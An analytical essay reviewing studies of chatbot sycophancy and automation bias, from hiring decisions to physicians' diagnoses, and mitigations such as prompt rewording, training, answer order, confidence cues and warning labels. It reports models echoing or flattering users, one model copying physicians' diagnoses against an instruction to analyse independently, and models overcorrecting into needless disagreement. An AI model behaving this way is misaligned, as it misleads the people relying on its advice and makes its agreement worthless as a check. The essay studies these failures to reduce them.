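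In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the chatbot could contribute facts and arithmetic. One participant was deciding how many tables of numbers to count, up to 20, for 25 cents each, and was leaning towards more. The baseline chatbot agreed that doing more could increase their earnings, but warned that repetitive work often takes longer than people expect. After the participant described the tables, it estimated that 20 of them would take 20 to 40 minutes and pay $5. The participant agreed to do ten.

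The wider data fit this explanation. Choices converged more when the baseline chatbot stated more checkable facts and, on tasks with right answers, when it mentioned a number close to the right one. They did not converge more when people chatted longer or when the chatbot asked more questions. These are correlations, and people more willing to change their minds may have asked for more facts.

The two experiments also conflict less than they seem to. Participants in both became more confident with an ordinary chatbot, and only Conlon and Schwardmann compared using one with using no chatbot.

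The difference between the tasks suggests that sycophancy does the most harm when a chatbot has little to add to what the user has told it. Private disputes are an obvious example, because the chatbot gets only one side's account. Conlon and Schwardmann also name politics and conflicts between groups as areas where validation might outweigh information. The manager's decision falls in between, because a chatbot may have a lot of information about hiring in general but has only her account of the two candidates.

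### Other chatbots and what users want

To check whether the experiment's chatbot was unusually balanced, the researchers sent the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, some as recent as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. On average, every model gave more support than opposition in its first replies. About 74% were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic version. Sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024.

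The baseline chatbot was therefore a fairly demanding test. But a first reply doesn't show how a model behaves when users push back, or after it has spent 50 messages endorsing a delusion. The scoring also counted a reply as balanced if it contained no recognisable argument for either side, which happened in 27% of cases.

Participants slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this difference was marginally significant. The model made a bigger difference. GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 points higher than GPT-4o for usefulness, and participants were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose it again.

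None of the chatbot versions was less sycophantic than the baseline, so the experiment can't show whether people would prefer a more balanced chatbot or make better choices with one. When the share of supporting arguments rose from 62% to 77%, the convergence shrank by 0.18 standard deviations. As a rough extrapolation, if the relationship is linear, a chatbot that supported both sides equally would produce a convergence of about 0.36 standard deviations instead of 0.22. Ordinary sycophancy would then reduce the convergence by about two fifths. But if users already discount the sycophancy they expect, as they do in the model, it may not reduce the convergence at all.

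### Short chats about unfamiliar problems

The experiment left out much of what makes sycophancy worrying. Each decision involved one conversation of at most four minutes, which gave the user and the chatbot little time to reinforce each other. Participants had also learned about most of the problems only minutes earlier. Someone who has just read the rules of an investment game is probably less attached to their first idea than a manager who has interviewed a candidate and liked her.

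The researchers also wrote the opening messages, and participants edited them only 14% of the time. The messages stated a leaning but did not argue for it or leave out inconvenient facts. A real user might argue for her view and omit those facts, which would give the chatbot less information to correct her with.

A minority could also be harmed without the average showing it. People in each group moved an average of about 0.11 standard deviations towards the other side. The same average would result if 90% of people moved 0.15 towards the other side and 10% moved 0.25 further away from it. Each participant made a given decision only once, either with or without a chat, so the data can't show which individuals would have chosen better alone.

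### Gains and errors among doctors

Medical studies can look for such harm more directly, because cases have right answers and researchers can separate good advice from bad. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly selected subset, an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 62% of cases without the assistant and 75% with it.

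The assistant also ran unseen in the other consultations, so its suggestions could be compared with diagnoses doctors made without seeing them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% if they could not. Many of the matching errors would therefore have happened anyway. The 17-percentage-point difference suggests some overreliance, but it was not statistically significant (P = .09).

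The assistant also seemed to do some harm that the average doesn't show. Accuracy was 44 points higher with the assistant on the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points lower on the easiest quarter. However, Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how often the unassisted doctors in the same experiment were right, with about three attempts per case. Some cases probably counted as easy because those doctors were lucky, so the assisted doctors would do worse on them even if the assistant had no effect. The same problem exaggerates the gain on hard cases.

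Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for copying in real consultations at two Chinese hospitals. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to talk to a chatbot on their own before seeing a specialist, to do so with help from staff, or to see the specialist without using it. The chatbot wrote a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialists read in about 15 seconds. Consultations were 29% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot on their own.

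The researchers then used a classifier to try to tell from the specialists' notes whether a patient had used the chatbot. It did little better than chance (P = 0.81), and the recorded diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that the doctors had not adopted the chatbot's output directly.

That conclusion is too strong. The reports matched the specialists' notes on about two thirds of diagnoses and contradicted them in 3% to 6% of cases, depending on the part of the notes. In the remaining cases, the specialists had left that part blank. If a chatbot usually suggests what a specialist would have written anyway, it is hard to tell whether the specialist copied it. A better test would examine the cases where the report was wrong. The trial does show that the reports did not noticeably change what specialists wrote, which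 is reassuring for a tool in everyday use.

### Citations that make wrong answers convincing

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the benefits and harms of AI advice separately. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published totals imply the following counts.

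| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | – | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | – | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | – |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | – |

When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA, but in only 2 of 25 cases where they thought none did. When CORA was right, they were also more likely to adopt its answer if they saw support (77% of cases) than if they saw none (34%).

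This doesn't prove that the citations caused the errors. Physicians judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously, which would be confirmation bias in favour of CORA's answer. The numbers are also small, and no group saw the answers without citations. CORA's answers did not depend on what the physicians thought, so sycophancy played no part.

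### When advice does more good than harm

Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is wrong and on how people respond to it. Let $e$ be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong. Let $G$ be the accuracy that people gain when the advice is right, and $L$ the accuracy they lose when it is wrong, both compared with no advice. The average change in accuracy is

$$(1-e)\,G - e\,L$$

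This is positive when

$$e < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA was right in 644 decisions, and physicians gained a net 104 right answers, so $G$ is 16.1 percentage points. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and physicians lost 17 right answers, so $L$ is 18.5 points. The break-even error rate is about 47%, far above CORA's actual rate of 12.5%. This assumes that people would respond the same way to less reliable advice, although they would probably start to distrust it.

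The estimate of $G$ may also be too high, since the physicians might have corrected some errors just by thinking again. But none of them corrected an error when CORA was also wrong, which suggests that they fixed few mistakes by rethinking alone, unless the wrong advice discouraged them from correcting themselves.

The rule treats every error as equally serious. If introducing an error does $k$ times as much harm as correcting one does good, $L$ becomes $kL$. For these physicians, the advice would stop being worthwhile when $k$ reached about 6. Applying the rule also requires a measure of what people would do without advice. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan compared error-free advice with flawed advice, so it can estimate only the sum of $G$ and $L$.

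A single error rate hides who receives the wrong advice. CORA was wrong in 9% of the decisions that physicians had first got right and 20% of those they had first got wrong, probably because some questions were hard for both. Sycophancy makes this difference larger. If a model repeats the user's answer in a share $\lambda$ of cases and is otherwise wrong at a rate of $e$, its error rate for people who start out wrong is

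$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,e$$

For people who start out right, the error rate falls to $(1-\lambda)\,e$, because the model sometimes repeats their correct view when it would otherwise have given wrong advice. A model can therefore have a low average error rate and still often give wrong advice to the people who most need correcting.

Whether a sycophantic model harms people who start out wrong depends on what they would have done without advice. Suppose that 20% of them would correct themselves unaided, that right advice raises this to 64%, and that wrong advice lowers it to 5% because people stop checking. The 64% is the rate among the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, and the other figures are invented. The gain from right advice, $G$, is then 44 points and the loss from wrong advice, $L$, is 15, so the break-even error rate is 75%. If the model is wrong 20% of the time when it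 isn't echoing these people, it can repeat their answers in up to about 68% of cases before it does more harm than good.

If 50% would have corrected themselves without advice, $G$ falls to 14 points and $L$ rises to 45. The break-even error rate is then 24%, and a model that echoes these people in more than about 5% of cases leaves them worse off than they would be with no advice. The same chatbot could therefore help a manager who would otherwise have decided on the spot but harm one who would otherwise have called the second candidate's referees.

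## Measures that reduce the combined error

When a chatbot echoes a manager's view and she skips a call she would otherwise have made to the second candidate's referees, she loses what they would have told her. She can avoid some of that loss by changing what she types. Developers can train the model to echo less, employers can set the order in which people and models answer, and designers can add signals that prompt users to look more closely. People can also learn to read replies more sceptically, although this has had the least success in tests.

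### Questions instead of statements

A model can't echo a view it hasn't been given. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how much a prompt's wording affects sycophancy. It used 40 yes/no questions with no agreed answer, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. An LLM turned each question into ten statements, from a bare claim to "I am convinced that...". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every version ten times, and two LLM graders scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

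Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and adding "I believe" or "I am convinced" to a claim produced more sycophancy than stating the claim alone. The researchers then tried three ways of reducing sycophancy in replies to statements. The table shows their published coefficients converted into odds.

| Measure | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, relative to no measure |
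|---|---|
| The model has an instruction to respond "without being sycophantic" | 0.54 |
| The model rewrites the statement as a question, then answers it | 0.38 |
| A second model rewrites the statement, and the first answers only the question | 0.19 |

The last version probably works best because the answering model never receives the user's claim. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced the odds by only about a fifth, so rewording a view is much less effective than leaving it out.

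Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the scoring. The graders looked for excessive agreement and alignment with the user's preferences, and a neutral question contains no preference. The topics also had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the replies became more accurate. It covered single replies to artificial prompts, and the median score across all conditions was only 1 out of 15. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatically rewriting prompts could subtly change their meaning, and that people who need reassurance may get less of it.

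The manager can still bias the model's answer when she phrases her prompt as a question, for example by asking whether her reasoning holds up, which reveals her choice, or by asking about only one candidate's strengths. A better prompt would include both candidates' files and ask which one fits the job. If her preference rests on something the files don't contain, that prompt leaves out real evidence. She can mostly avoid this problem by describing what she saw, such as how each candidate handled a difficult question, without adding her verdict.

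*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) lists several remedies for sycophancy that people in an earlier study reported trying, including asking again to verify an answer, requesting alternatives and relying on AI less. The reports don't show whether these remedies work.

### Training against sycophancy

Developers have tried to train sycophancy out of models since at least 2023. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) examined Google's PaLM models, which sometimes agreed with a wrong sum because the user did, even when they could identify it as wrong. Further training on artificial examples made them less likely to follow the user's opinion. It worked best when the researchers first removed examples with claims that the model couldn't identify as true or false, since such examples can hardly teach it to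 put truth before opinion.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a more recent attempt to reduce sycophancy through training. The company studied about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 25% of those about relationships, compared with 9% overall, and it was twice as common when users pushed back as when they didn't. Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship scenarios for training, based on the ways users had pushed back. Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

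To test the new models, the company gave them the openings of real conversations in which an earlier Claude model had been sycophantic, then graded what they wrote next. This test is demanding because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. It resembles the test of recovery that Mehta and colleagues recommended after studying delusional conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and the rate also fell on other subjects.

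Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, because much else changed between the two models. The conversations came from users who had chosen to send feedback, and a Claude model did the grading. The grader also gave credit for holding a position when challenged, and a model that held its position even when it was wrong could get that credit too.

### Needless disagreement

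A model can score well on sycophancy tests by never changing its answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for this behavior in four recent commercial models and two smaller open ones. They asked multiple-choice questions and added a suggestion that contradicted the model's answer. They attributed the suggestion either to the user or to a seemingly trustworthy source, such as a textbook. The suggestion was wrong on half the questions and corrected the model's mistake on the other half.

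| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Sonnet 5 gave way to users much too easily, but it distinguished better than Opus 5 between strong and weak support. Its odds of adopting a suggestion were about 14 times higher when the suggestion came from the trustworthy source than when it came from the user, while for Opus 5 they were only 1.4 times higher. Opus 5 would score far better on a test of sycophancy alone, even though it rejected the trustworthy source almost three quarters of the time.

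Opus 5 may hold its answers more firmly, perhaps with good reason, but that can't explain changes within a single model. When the researchers added instructions against deferring to the user, the models became less likely to defer to the user and also less likely to follow trustworthy sources. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models).

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that this kind of sycophancy is partly a misuse of a valuable ability, revising an answer in light of new information. Telling models that only a private grader would see the answer barely changed how often they followed a user's false belief, so the sycophancy doesn't seem to come from trying to please the reader. In open models, disabling a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made them less responsive to reliable corrections.

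*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found a similar trade-off for both training and instructions, often even when the researchers optimised for both goals at once. This seems to conflict with Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that models have separate internal patterns for agreeing with true and false claims. But their models could already identify which claims were true. Distinguishing evidence from mere insistence may be harder when a model is unsure of the answer.

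Instructions can also backfire. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), an explicit instruction against sycophancy made Llama agree with users more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and disagreed more than they otherwise would have. Dubois and colleagues found that a similar instruction helped, but their scale had no penalty for needless disagreement, so overcorrection would have scored as an improvement.

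Needless disagreement could make decisions worse. In the earlier worked example, the manager is right on 70% of questions and the model on 80%. A model that echoes her half the time can still raise her accuracy to 75%. Suppose it instead contradicts her on a random half of the questions, whether or not she is right. When it disagrees, she is right 61% of the time, so she does best to ignore its objections and stay at 70%. If she gave in to all of them, her accuracy would fall to 55%. Contradiction gives her no false reassurance, but in this example it leaves her decisions less accurate than the same amount of echoing would.

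### Who answers first

Employers can influence both the person's judgment and the AI's response by setting the order in which they work. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders with 70 US physicians, who worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers.

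Physicians who consulted the AI first averaged 85%. Those who answered on their own first averaged 75%, then 82% after consulting it. The 3.0-point difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 percentage points). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone averaged 87%, so neither order clearly improved on accepting its answers.

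When the AI went second, it had the physician's diagnoses but was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. The preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports that the transcripts suggested it had not done so. The researchers therefore compared 29 cases from each group. When the AI had seen the physician's diagnoses, its own list included all three in 48% of cases. When it had not, its list included all three diagnoses given for the same case by a physician in the other group in only 3% of cases. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

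These figures suggest that most of the complete matches came from copying, though a physician who saw all three diagnoses in the AI's list would probably have taken this for confirmation. The copying did not necessarily make the list worse, since it had room for five diagnoses, but it made the AI's agreement less informative. The physicians don't seem to have allowed for that, since about 96% in both groups agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. The analysis was small and unplanned, and newer models may follow such an instruction better.

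It is safer for a hiring manager to keep her judgement and the model's separate until both are complete. She first writes down which candidate she would choose and how sure she is. She then opens a new conversation that has no memory of earlier ones, supplies both candidates' files and asks which fits the job better, without mentioning her choice. The model can't echo a choice that isn't in the conversation, and she can't quietly change her first answer to match the model's because she has a record of it. Anything the model writes after she reveals her choice is no longer an independent check.

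In the worked example, this restores the full value of the model's agreement. It also gives the manager more work, because she and the model now disagree on 38% of questions, up from 19% when the model echoes her half the time. If she could settle every disagreement correctly, she would be right on 94% of questions, compared with 82% with the echoing model.

Having the person and the model answer separately doesn't remove errors that both would have made, and Shi and colleagues found many of those. The model also still depends on the files the person chooses to supply. People who have committed to an answer may resist good advice, which could be one reason the AI-first group did better on final diagnoses and next steps. Separate answers are a good way to find possible errors, but someone still has to investigate them.

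### Signals beside the answer

An interface can point people towards the answers that most need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians trained to use AI, who assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation.

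The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, which had no cues, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points. The cues might therefore recover about half of such a loss, but the trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the true benefit could be very small. Physicians saw both cues together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. The overall score includes the three sound recommendations, so some of the gain may have come from physicians trusting those more.

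According to the trial's registered plan, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in ChatGPT's recommendation, and the average sets the colour of the traffic light. The light is red if the average falls below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it is 100%, and orange in between. GPT-5.1, one of the three raters, is also the model that gave the recommendation.

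Planted errors suit this design because the researchers introduced them, which gives GPT-5.1 a reasonable chance of spotting them. In ordinary use, the errors would be GPT-5.1's own, and it might rate them as highly as its correct answers. Averaging can also hide one rater's objection. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85% and two raters were 95% confident in a wrong answer, the third rater's confidence would have to be below 65% to turn the light red.

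Errors that all three models share would be worse. If each rater independently misses 30% of wrong recommendations, all three miss 2.7% of them. But suppose all three miss the same fifth of wrong recommendations, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but all three now miss about 20%. In those cases, the absence of a red light would give the physician another reason to trust a wrong answer, which could make automation bias worse.

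The raters could also influence one another through the text they read. Avena and colleagues found that wrong arguments written by one model often misled other models, and these raters judge a recommendation written by a model. They would be more independent if they diagnosed the case before reading the recommendation. Discussion between models can also fail, since Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *AI Consilium* that pressure for consensus can suppress a correct minority view.

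Explanations are another common aid, but they can persuade people as well as inform them. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another study they cite, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

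### Warnings and training for users

The easiest measure is to warn people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the chat that identified the chatbot as AI, warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or gave that warning and added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

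The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But no label significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

Despite these results, explicit warnings may still modestly reduce people's belief that they are right. The confidence intervals for the two explicit warnings include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 standard deviations, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. For willingness to repair the relationship, the interval for the strongest warning rules out a benefit of that size. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic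 chatbots caused in political discussions.

A user can't tell from a general warning which replies are slanted or what they leave out. Similarly, the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations knew her chatbot might be sycophantic but not how often. In Enke's experiment, reminding participants about the specific numbers they couldn't see roughly halved their error. A chatbot's interface could likewise display a reminder that the manager has supplied interview notes for only one candidate, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test such a warning.

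Scepticism can also do harm if people apply it equally to good and bad advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, AI advice raised the physicians' accuracy by 11.8 points overall. If a warning had made them respond a fifth less to all advice, right or wrong, it would have prevented some of the errors the advice caused, but the overall gain would have fallen to about 9.4 points.

Training people to use AI has had mixed results. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI-literacy lesson did not reduce people's reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, planted errors still misled some physicians who had received training. However, Cusacovich and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that AI support helps physicians more when they also receive such training. These findings can be consistent if training mainly teaches people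 to get more from good advice.

### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to high-risk AI systems, including tools for evaluating job candidates. Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it.

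The Act originally scheduled most of these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so anyone relying on Article 14 should check which date is in force.

Article 14 calls for awareness, but the experiment with warning labels suggests that people can become more wary of a chatbot without changing their decisions. The article also doesn't mention models that fit their answers to the user. A general chatbot that the manager consults on her own initiative may not count as a high-risk system.

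### Tests against both biases

A full test of any measure would need to cover both the model's sycophancy and the person's bias. The main experiments each cover only part of this.

| Experiment | Did the model's agreement with the user vary? | Did people make decisions? | Separate measure of each person's bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, rewriting prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, instructions | Yes | No | No |
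| Everett and colleagues, order of answers | Yes, as a side effect | Yes | No |
| Nudge trial, accuracy cues | No, the advice was fixed | Yes | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, warning labels | No, the model always took the user's side | Yes | No |

None of these studies tested a measure against both biases at once. Researchers could do so by using the design needed to detect a statistical interaction between the biases and applying the measure to a random half of the participants. A natural first candidate is to have the person and the model each make a judgement before seeing the other's, which should prevent the model from echoing the person and limit the person's anchoring on the model. Everett and colleagues came close to testing this, but the model in their second group saw the physicians' answers before giving its own.
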